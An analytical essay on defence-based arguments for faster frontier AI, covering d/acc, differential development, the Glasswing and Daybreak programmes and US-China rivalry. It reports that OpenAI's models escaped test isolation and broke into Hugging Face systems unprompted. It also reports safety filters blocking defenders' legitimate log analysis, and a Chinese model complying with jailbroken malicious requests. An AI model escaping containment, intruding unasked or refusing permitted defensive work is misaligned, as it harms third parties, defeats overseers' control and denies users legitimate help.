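# Defence as a reason to race: how cyberdefence, biodefence and rivalry are used to justify faster frontier AI

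## Defensive acceleration, differential development and what counts as racing

Companies that build the most capable AI models often give defence as a reason for building them quickly. They argue that attackers will eventually have powerful AI, so defenders should have it first, and someone responsible must therefore hurry to build it. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the best reason he sees to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need protection against the dangers of other AI. He adds that this need must not excuse recklessness.

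OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which announced a billion dollars of subsidised access for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and small banks, describes a "defender's window", an opportunity that will close once attackers have comparable tools. In *The Defender's Window*, published a few weeks earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, urged organisations to give their security teams a capable AI agent at once, from OpenAI or a competitor. He had pointed a publicly available model at his own website, where it found 13 weaknesses in about fifteen minutes and fixed them over the next hour.

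Those organisations can follow Brockman's advice with models already on sale, whereas Pachocki argues for building new ones. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, and its *general capability* is what it can do across most tasks, as opposed to a skill useful only for protection. The dispute is over when a defensive purpose justifies going beyond existing models and building general capability faster.

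### Buterin's programme

People who answer "often" tend to share a vocabulary with defensive acceleration, or d/acc, a programme with a quite different origin. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed it in a November 2023 essay and reworked it in *d/acc* (2025). The name plays on e/acc, or "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants technological progress in general to go as fast as possible. Buterin shares much of the movement's impatience, for instance with regulators who hold back vaccines and tests, but disagrees with it about the direction of progress.

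The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. The programme is to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, and to prefer those that do not give a central authority more power. Buterin connects these aims because he thinks free societies last longest where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, whereas on the open steppe, where defence is hard, people fight until the strongest rules.

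He divides defence into physical and digital, and each of these into two. Large-scale physical defence includes missile shields, but he puts more weight on infrastructure that survives a shock, such as solar panels and batteries that keep a town running when supply lines fail. Small-scale physical defence is mostly biology, with open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air as the leading examples. He splits digital defence by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence, which includes secure chips inside phones, deals with attacks they easily agree about, such as breaking into a bank account. Information defence deals with misleading content, which they agree about much less. His favourite example is Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on the social network X when users who normally disagree find it helpful.

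Buterin explained the combination by describing what goes wrong when one part is missing. Decentralised acceleration without defence leaves the world as easy to attack as before, open to catastrophe or to a strongman who offers protection and then stays in power. Defence without decentralisation relies on a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger, and he cites the possibility that government-funded virus research started the Covid pandemic. Defence without acceleration means holding back technology in general, which forgoes large benefits and rewards whoever cheats.

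### The exception for AI

Buterin is optimistic about most technologies. Life expectancy rose enormously over the last century despite two world wars, and newer technologies have often repaired the damage done by older ones. Those repairs took deliberate effort (the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it), but there was time to make them.

He doubts that AI will allow that time. He regards it as a new kind of mind that may overtake the human one, so he thinks the rise of humans over other apes is a much better comparison than the printing press. A superintelligent system, meaning one far beyond human ability, might kill everyone if it turned against people, leaving nobody to build the corrected version. He also worries about outcomes short of extinction. Humans might live on as something like pets of machines that make all the decisions, or under a government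 that no longer needs anyone's cooperation because it has surveillance and robot soldiers.

Others reject the exception, for opposing reasons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the large economic and social effects of AI will take decades, because inventing a method, turning it into applications and getting people to adopt them each proceed at their own pace. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects the opposite. It argues that if AI can replace human labour and raise growth rates tenfold, stopping it would resemble stopping electricity in 1880. The first view, if correct, weakens the case for both Buterin's alarm and hurrying, since a lead of some months matters little in a change that takes decades. The second implies that any delay would bring large losses, and Buterin, who also considers those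 losses very large, has to answer it.

In 2023 Buterin proposed building protective technology and avoiding the riskiest kinds of superintelligence, with no particular plan for slowing anything down. Critics concerned with AI safety replied that this would be enough if strong AI were fifty years away. But they thought it might take only three years to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the best humans at every kind of cognitive work, and another three to reach superintelligence. They argued that vaccine platforms and hardened software would not be ready by then. Buterin called this the most compelling objection he had met, and in his 2025 essay he proposed two policies in response.

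The milder one is legal liability for the users of an AI system, its developers and providers, and perhaps the owners of any equipment that a rogue system takes over, which would give everyone with a vulnerable server a reason to secure it. He would turn to the other, a mechanism in the hardware, only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Each industrial-scale AI machine would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep working only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not be specific to a device, so authorising one machine would authorise them all, and no government could quietly exempt its own army. Consumer laptops would stay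 outside the scheme.

Buterin expects developers to lose little as long as nobody uses the brake, and he expects it to stay useful longer than rules based on one feature of current models, such as training cost. He does not dwell on the fact that, because all three signatures are required, any one of the bodies could halt the world's large AI machines by not signing. The scheme would also reach only hardware built with the chip, so a brake agreed today would take effect gradually, as data centres replaced their equipment. The pause is meant to give defences time to develop, and he calls both policies stopgaps because what takes a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later.

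It should also bind everyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then make China accept limits on its computing power. Buterin thinks this risks combining the faults of a race with those of centralised control. His polls had suggested to him that people trust nobody with such a lead. He asked followers on several platforms whether they would rather see one body hold advanced AI alone for ten years or see everyone wait ten years, and a majority chose to wait in all nine polls. The polls were small and measured the opinions of his followers.

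### An idea about order

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper, before d/acc. He doubted that a ban on any commercially attractive technology could be completely effective, but thought people could still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) reprints Bostrom's passage with a critical commentary.

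In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues restated the principle for governments and research funders and centred it on the relative timing of technologies. They also widened the list of technologies to develop first, adding to defences both safety features that make a risky technology less harmful and substitutes that do the same job at less risk, such as low-emission energy in place of coal.

Speed matters here only through its effect on whether the danger or the protection arrives first. Let *D* be the year in which a dangerous capability becomes widely available and *P* the year in which protection is in place wherever it matters. The world is exposed for *P* − *D* years. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger needs ten years of research, while the protection needs eight years of research and then four years of installation. Then *D* is 10, *P* is 12, and the world is exposed for two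 years.

Doubling the speed of all research would bring the danger forward from year 10 to year 5. Research on the protection would take four years instead of eight, but installing it would still take four, so it would arrive in year 8 and the exposure would grow from two years to three. If installation also went twice as fast, the exposure would shrink to one year. Doubling the speed of only the research on protection would put it in place in year 8, two years before the danger. Delaying the danger by three years, without speeding anything up, would also put the protection in place first. Differential development can therefore mean going faster, going slower, or doing each in different fields. General acceleration reduces the exposure only if it brings protection forward by more years than it brings the danger forward.

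Bostrom's own paper shows how easily the idea can turn into an argument for speed. He named superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting early, because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and it would shorten the vulnerable period between dangerous nanotechnology and the defences against it. This is the case of faster installation in the example above. Nielsen objects that the benefit is far from obvious, since superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Yet he has also come to think it plausible that people will need superintelligence for protection, which he finds unsettling. Bostrom also made an exception that contains much of the present argument for staying ahead. He held that advances which help offence and defence equally are neutral for security unless countries "we identify as responsible" make them,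 in which case they add to a useful superiority.

More generally, Nielsen complains that informed people cannot agree on which technologies are defensive. Some of the people he has asked find it obvious that brain-computer interfaces are defensive because they might help humans keep up with machines, while others find it just as obvious that they are not, because a company or a state might use them to control people. He concludes that funders should keep re-examining their classifications and should ask independent evaluators to do it. This advice is also quite relevant to a developer that certifies its own product as defensive.

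### Balance, dilemma and race

Four further terms run through the whole dispute.

The *offence-defence balance* is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend with a given technology. High stone walls favoured the defenders of medieval towns until cannon made the walls easy to breach. A single invention can shift the balance, which can also differ between fields.

A *dual-use* technology is useful to both attackers and defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that its models' success rate on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a prepared system, rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November. The score measures a skill that engineers can use to find security flaws before release and thieves can use to find them afterwards.

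In a *security dilemma*, one state's protective measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. One of Nielsen's ambiguous cases is Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against long-range missiles. Many analysts warned that the shield, though it sounded purely defensive, would make the United States more willing to strike first because it would no longer fear retaliation, and that the Soviet Union might act rashly in anticipation.

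For racing, the most careful definition comes from two philosophers who oppose it. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, an actor races if its conduct in frontier AI development is driven primarily by the goal of speeding up its own work and so reaching AGI before others. Two priorities follow: to avoid anything that would slow oneself down, whether outside rules or voluntary restraint, and to try to slow one's competitors. They find four assumptions behind the view:

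1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever alone controls it gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. Somebody else is racing already, or probably will.

With these in place, the situation looks to the racers like a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the following payoffs and ask readers to consider only their ranking.

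| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out their opponents' view of the race as a table of payoffs for two rivals, A and B, and then reject it. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

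Their definition depends on motive, which outsiders can rarely see. Under it, a company that trained ever larger models purely to protect hospitals would not be racing, even if it behaved exactly like a company trying to win. The term *capability racing* is more useful if it means both developing frontier models mainly to be ahead and resisting measures that would slow one's own work, since outsiders can observe the resistance. Pachocki's essay fits the first part of this definition better than the second. He says OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. But he also wants regulators to mandate safety bars for continued development, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much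 longer. On this definition, whether OpenAI is racing depends on what it does when such a rule would delay one of its own models.

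## The case that defenders need the most capable models first

Developers have worked out the defensive argument most fully for cybersecurity. Nobody has published all of it in one place, but the parts that Anthropic and OpenAI put forward during 2026 fit together in four steps:

1. Skill at finding and fixing security flaws comes with general skill at programming.
2. Attackers will have the same skill within months of its first appearance.
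3. Whoever builds a model first decides who uses it first.
4. A developer who would decide carefully should therefore be at the frontier.

### From programming skill to a place at the frontier

The best evidence that security skill comes with programming skill is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, announced in April 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic attributes the model's security abilities to its strength in coding and reasoning.

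Finding a flaw in a program requires reading it and working out how it will behave on input its author never expected. Repairing the flaw takes the same understanding, and so does writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. In one case, Mythos Preview combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

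A company that improves its coding assistant will therefore help both attackers and defenders, whether or not it cares about security. It can still influence which side benefits more. Brockman writes that OpenAI has begun training its models specifically to write highly secure code. He also wants to use the models' mathematical ability for formal verification, which means proving that a program has the intended security properties. Defenders gain much more from this than attackers do.

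Both companies expect a short *diffusion lag*, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Brockman noted in the summer of 2026 that several companies had released open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, with cyber skills only a few months behind the best. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that it expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

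OpenAI's April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, treats it as almost certain that capable models will become available worldwide. On that view, a developer can influence only what defenders do before then. OpenAI also concedes that criminals do not need the best models, since middling ones already help them with phishing and malware.

If only one company has a capable model, that company can give it to security teams before the public, a practice known as *staged access*. This head start is the defender's window. According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, defenders then have two advantages: they can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and they can use frontier models while attackers have only open-weight ones. The first advantage disappears for open-source software, because anyone can read the code. Much of the internet runs on such software,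 so defenders' advantage there depends almost entirely on having the better model.

The developer also has to keep control of the model, so OpenAI's plan puts heavy weight on preventing theft and unauthorised copying. In July 2026 OpenAI lost control in another way. According to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to attack it. A developer that builds a model first can choose its first users only if it keeps the model contained.

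The last step, from having that choice to needing a place at the frontier, assumes that others will build the models anyway and that the developer is careful. OpenAI has long reasoned this way. Pachocki recalls that around 2017 the company sought far more computing power than it had planned, because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. The argument gives a careful developer a reason to be ahead of attackers, but the four steps do not settle how fast everyone should move.

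### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic used its lead through Project Glasswing. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, rather than putting the model on general sale. The partners were to scan their own systems and open-source code, and to share what they learned as far as they could.

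Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security work. Of the donation, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security organisations and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

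In June, with more than 10,000 serious flaws already found, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, this time including suppliers of power, water and health care. It looked for organisations where a breach could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

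By then Anthropic had concluded that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking them, reporting them to the right people and installing fixes, so it began to shift its support towards that work. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, while Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations. Anthropic said it could not simply release the model to the rest because it had no safeguards strong and precise enough to block attackers without also blocking defenders, and knew of no other developer that had them.

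OpenAI, by contrast, rejected confining such models to "a very small number of approved partners" in its April plan, arguing that attackers would not wait. It proposed "controlled acceleration", which means getting advanced models to trusted defenders quickly while keeping the ability to monitor those defenders and cut off their access. Someone who wants to harden their own code needs little vetting. An organisation that wants a more powerful or more permissive model has to accept identity checks, legal undertakings and closer monitoring, and OpenAI can lower its quota or withdraw access if it detects abuse.

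This approach became Daybreak, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's main models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. By September, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval.

The billion dollars that OpenAI committed that month goes first to defenders in the United States, and the company wants them to use it within six months. A small water utility may have nobody who can operate such a model, so OpenAI also started a training pilot with a body that shares threat information among American states and local governments. More than 35 products and services from other security firms now include OpenAI's models. Larger institutions use the models directly. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published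 in November.

The two companies' access policies had become more similar by then. On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger verification programme with three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Qualifying security professionals can apply to the programme. Each company now checks applicants and gives them more capability, or fewer restrictions, as its trust in them grows.

### The Defense Factory and its curves

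At the start of September, OpenAI described how it defends itself. Its *Defense Factory* runs continuously, with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, doing most of the routine work. The agents list the company's systems, search them for flaws, try to reproduce each flaw in an isolated copy, find the team responsible and prepare a repair, which is tested again after installation. People review the changes with large consequences.

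The operation grew out of an emergency effort that involved more than 250 people. Agents produced many reports, but 37 per cent were duplicates, and fewer than one in five held up when agents tried to reproduce the flaw in running software. Engineers also found that some repairs they had accepted into the code were not running on the company's machines. OpenAI has the best models, its own source code and a large technical staff, yet it still had to spend much of its effort sorting reports and installing repairs, and a hospital would find this harder.

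The description includes a drawing of the defender's window that plots cyber capability against time. The curves for the frontier and for widely available models both rise at an increasing rate. The defenders' curve stays flat until they adopt continuous defence, then climbs in an S shape until it joins the frontier. The window is the coloured area between the defenders' curve and the curve for widely available models.

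In the Japanese edition of *Defense Factory*, OpenAI describes these curves in words and adds that they are illustrations, not measured results or forecasts. The drawing therefore doesn't show how long the window will last, and it isn't evidence that ordinary organisations can keep up with the frontier. It also places attackers and defenders on one scale, although an intruder may need only one way in, while defenders have to install repairs on every machine that matters.

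The defenders in the drawing catch up by changing how they work. Faster frontier progress could give them a larger lead in capability without giving them more time to make those changes. Suppose frontier models gain 2 points of capability a month and widely available models follow six months behind, which makes the gap 12 points. If progress doubles to 4 points a month and the lag stays the same, the gap grows to 24 points, but defenders still have only six months between first using a capability and facing attackers who have it too.

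Speed therefore helps when defenders have to be more capable than an attacker at a given moment, but it doesn't give them more time for *remediation*, which means finding a weakness, fixing it and installing the fix everywhere it matters. It may also leave them with more to repair in each six-month period, because a stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed.

### The open letter of August 2026

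OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned on 27 August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks carried out with AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The warning later had 156 signatories, according to OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*.

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* is a signed appeal to four groups. It asks every organisation to treat security with the urgency of an incident, fix its most dangerous weaknesses first and check that the fixes work. Where an organisation cannot repair a system without interrupting an essential service, the appeal asks it to protect that system in other ways.

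The letter proposes that security companies test defences continuously against frontier models, help operators of critical infrastructure in person, and measure progress by the number of organisations protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work. It proposes that governments pay for the defence of essential services that lack staff or money, speed up trusted-access programmes and "impose costs on attackers". Its proposals for frontier AI companies include responsible access to models, significant funding, training and private reporting of flaws.

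None of this binds the signatories. The letter contains no sums or deadlines, and no procedure for checking whether a company has done what it agreed to. A week later, OpenAI put a figure on its own part, with the billion dollars for Daybreak. The letter is more specific about tools, recommending cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems. That is sensible advice, and it implies that much of the work does not need the most capable model.

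The signatories never ask for faster development of frontier models. They say the worldwide spread of cyber capabilities can be a net positive, because "no single company should control the future". This is in tension with the idea that a careful company should get each new capability first, although the signatories may have meant only that no company should be the sole holder of a capability for long.

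### Faster access and faster development

Like the letter, most of the companies' documents are about getting existing models to defenders. The table shows what the companies want to speed up and what they want for model development.

| Document (2026) | What should happen faster | What should happen to development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Glasswing, April | Defensive use of a model that already existed | The United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" |
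| OpenAI's action plan, April | Access for trusted defenders | No request for more speed |
| Open letter, August | Repairs, funding and access | No request for more speed |
| Pachocki's essay, September | Defensive systems, and the much smarter models they need | Scaling only as far as confidence in safety allows |
| OpenAI's blueprint, October | Access, repairs and new security rules | Pacing, so that safety keeps up with capability |

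Only Pachocki says outright that defence is a reason to train much smarter models quickly. Anthropic comes close, because keeping the decisive lead it calls for requires continued development, at least while rivals keep developing. The other documents at most imply the idea. Readers who learn that defenders need frontier models, and that the rest of the world will soon catch up with today's frontier, may conclude that somebody must push the frontier further. This follows only if defenders would gain more from the next model than from extra time to use the present one.

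Whether defenders need the most capable models depends on the kind of defence. Much of the work in Glasswing and Daybreak is clearing bugs, excessive permissions and weak passwords that have built up over decades. These repairs usually last, and existing models are already good at finding the problems. OpenAI's own playbook defines the defender's window as an opportunity to strengthen defences "with today's AI". For this work, more time would help defenders more than another jump in capability.

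Pachocki expects a different threat, agents that pursue their own objectives, bargain with people, and trick or blackmail them. He wants aligned AI that can stop such agents in real time and invent new protective measures. The case for building new models is much stronger here, because today's might be useless against an opponent several generations ahead. Even so, defenders only have to keep pace with the attackers they actually face, and those attackers would be weaker too if everyone developed models more slowly.

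After the break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its own model training, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Like Brockman, Altman thinks defenders are short of time, but he is prepared to make developers wait for them, whereas Brockman wants defenders to hurry.

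That July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build tools for slowing development if this became necessary. Pachocki signed it, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Fortune (2026).

Pacing then became official OpenAI policy, at least in outline. In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that if a company cannot meet safety standards without slowing the growth of capabilities, the standards should take priority. In the blueprint of 21 October, OpenAI made "pacing the frontier" one of three parts of its policy, alongside empowering cyber defenders. It asked governments to require AI developers, the companies that run or deploy their models, and users to secure the systems they control.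 It said detailed proposals on pacing would follow soon.

The two policies are compatible only if a slowdown also delays the models that attackers will use, so that defenders gain time. If only the leading American companies slowed down while developers of open-weight models carried on, the lag between them would shrink and defenders would have less time. This is why OpenAI's proposals for pacing rely on collective action, government incentives and international cooperation. Until such arrangements exist, companies can still cite the danger of losing the lead as a reason not to slow down.

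### Marketing and gatekeeping

The programmes also advertise their owners' products. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* product page, the company's billion dollars takes the form of credits. A credit costs OpenAI only what it spends running the model, which may be much less than the price, and an organisation that builds its security around Daybreak for six months may well pay for it afterwards. Anthropic's credits were worth up to 25 times its cash donations. Warnings that defenders have only months left also help to sell defensive tools.

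The companies have partial answers to this. Brockman's advice to adopt an AI agent covers competitors' products too. Anthropic held back a model it could have sold to everybody, and it published evidence that outsiders can check. It described flaws that maintainers had already fixed. For many others it released a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. The hash doesn't reveal the details now, but it lets anyone confirm later that Anthropic had them at the time. This evidence supports the claim that the models are strong, but it doesn't show whether credits are the best form of help. Cash might do more for maintainers who are short of staff.

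Another complaint is about who gets access. The first Glasswing partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, along with the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. A small competitor outside the group had to protect its customers with weaker tools. Such an arrangement can resemble a cartel even if nobody intends one, because the developer and its partners share a valuable advantage and the developer decides who may join. OpenAI made a milder version of this complaint in its April plan, arguing against limiting frontier capabilities to a few selected organisations.

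Default safeguards can also block defenders who have no special status. An article in the security and strategy publication War on the Rocks says that Hugging Face staff investigating the July break-in first tried commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The models could not tell a defender from an attacker, and their safety systems blocked the work. The staff then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran themselves, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

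The episode supports OpenAI's demand for wider access. It also complicates the case for staying at the frontier, because the victim of a frontier model defended itself with a model that anyone can download.

Anthropic responds to the complaint about access by saying that safeguards have to come first, and it has expanded access twice while working on them. It has also suggested that an independent body, with members from the private and public sectors, might eventually be the best place for this work. OpenAI responds by lowering the barriers for vetted users. Lehane adds that rules made by democratic governments would replace the laboratories' private rules and so reduce the concentration of power. He also opposes using safety policy to restrict open models.

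For now, each company decides which applicants can use its models, but its decisions are not always final. In 2026 the US government used its export control powers to order the suspension of all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

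## The case that staying ahead of adversaries is itself defence

People who make the national-security case for AI leadership worry more about governments, above all China's, than about criminals who could use a capable hacking model to rob a bank or shut down a hospital. They argue that AI will decide which states are militarily strong and that authoritarian governments will keep building it whatever democracies do. On this view, a large lead would protect democracies and give them time to make the technology safe, so staying ahead is a form of defence even before anyone uses the models to protect anything.

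### What a lead could do

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the boldest version of the military claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show what a military lead can do, he cites the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition of roughly equal size destroyed it in a hundred-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

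Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He expects the leader to be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them.

Amodei is less certain but has the same worry. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than people. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he writes that such a system might locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that watch for missile launches, so relying on nuclear deterrence would be too risky. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, he suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing the US Marines of the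 Second World War.

The Gulf War shows what happens when one army has much better equipment, but not how a few years' lead in AI models becomes better equipment, since the coalition's troops already had their weapons. Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* raised a similar doubt about American policy, which they thought assumes that technological leadership automatically becomes military advantage.

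Anthropic argues that a government that controls a model with a new skill in targeting or in finding software flaws can deploy that skill within weeks. That is plausible for hacking, where the model is most of the weapon. Drones and missile interceptors still have to be built in factories, so Aschenbrenner's comparison also depends on robots that can build more robot factories.

Proponents say losing this contest would be worse than losing an ordinary arms race because of what an authoritarian winner could do at home. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police officers who may refuse an order. Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Anthropic argue that AI could end this dependence by providing machines that never disobey and software that searches everyone's messages for dissent. Amodei adds that several blocs could each repress their own people this way even if none could conquer the others.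 A lead alone would not prevent that, because China could still build such a system a year or two later unless democracies used their advantage to stop it, as Amodei hopes they would.

Neither man expects a treaty on slowing down to solve the problem. Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" and explains why with a Cold War example. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. But if a few months' lead in AI brings complete dominance, a country could gain everything by running a secret programme, and each side will suspect the other of doing so.

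Amodei calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democratic world slowed down, and he sees no way to convince them to stop. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy built on these predictions as contrary to America's own security interests.

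### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) presented the argument through two scenarios and a list of requests to policymakers. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and thought the right policies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

In the good scenario, American companies release models in 2028 that are as large a step forward as Mythos Preview was, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that lead to harden their networks, attract allies and write the rules for the technology.

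In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster in its economy and army, and its cheap data centres spread through poorer countries. Its military hackers gain further access to infrastructure in most of the world.

In Anthropic's bad scenario, American companies still have the best models, so it evidently doesn't think being first is enough. It counts four fronts in the competition: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. It ranks capability first but accepts that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by using them better. It also thinks the word "race" can mislead, because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a couple of years means complete dominance, which depends on something much closer to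 a finish line.

Anthropic's most concrete argument is that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model as strong as Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have been the first to use its hacking skills and could have turned them against American infrastructure. Instead, the makers of the Firefox browser got access, and in April they fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025.

This is a good reason to care who is first, but it is weaker evidence of how fast the winner had to go. With a lead of several months, American companies could have taken somewhat longer to build such a model and still been first. A Chinese laboratory could have overtaken them only if their delay was longer than the lead and nothing had slowed the laboratory as well.

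Anthropic also argues that a close race is worse for safety than a wide lead, because it puts pressure on companies to release models without careful testing and makes governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead.

Its evidence is about safety work in China. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations, and none had disclosed any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8 per cent.

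These figures are a good reason not to want a Chinese laboratory in front. They don't show that a close race makes American companies careless. Anthropic bases that claim on reasoning about incentives. The reasoning is plausible, but American companies face the same incentives when they compete with one another, and they would keep competing if every Chinese laboratory closed.

In the good scenario, the American lead is also still growing in 2028. This is awkward, because a country that used its lead to be careful would expect the lead to shrink, unless its rivals slowed down even more. Anthropic writes that democracies would have breathing room to set rules, but it doesn't say how many months, if any, it would delay its own models.

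### From an entente to a buffer

Amodei has been more specific about how to use a lead, and his emphasis has changed over two years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear, perhaps temporary, advantage by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly", and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as the stick and a share of AI's benefits as the carrot, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. More and more countries would join until the remaining adversaries found it better to stop competing. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

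By January 2026 he was looking for a way to slow down a little. He called a general slowdown untenable but thought a limited one would work. Democracies would hold autocracies back for a few years by denying them chips and chip-making equipment, and would use that time to build AI more carefully. Common legal rules would restrain competition between companies inside the democracies.

This plan avoids Amodei's objection to treaties, because it doesn't require China to agree to anything. He thinks it could gain a few years at most, since China will eventually make its own chips, and he wants democracies to keep moving fast enough to beat the autocracies comfortably.

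The June essay turns the entente into something closer to an alliance. Its members would share chips freely and deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, and defend one another with AI-led cyberdefences, drones and intelligence. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. The plan no longer includes rapid scaling, and more of it is defensive in the ordinary sense of building things that protect people.

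Amodei thinks a lead could be dangerous even if democracies hold it. In January he ranked who might seize power with AI, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, democratic governments second and AI companies fourth. He compares AI in democratic hands to an immune system, which is necessary but can turn on the body it protects. He would forbid democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, but would let them use it for national defence in every way that doesn't make them more like their adversaries.

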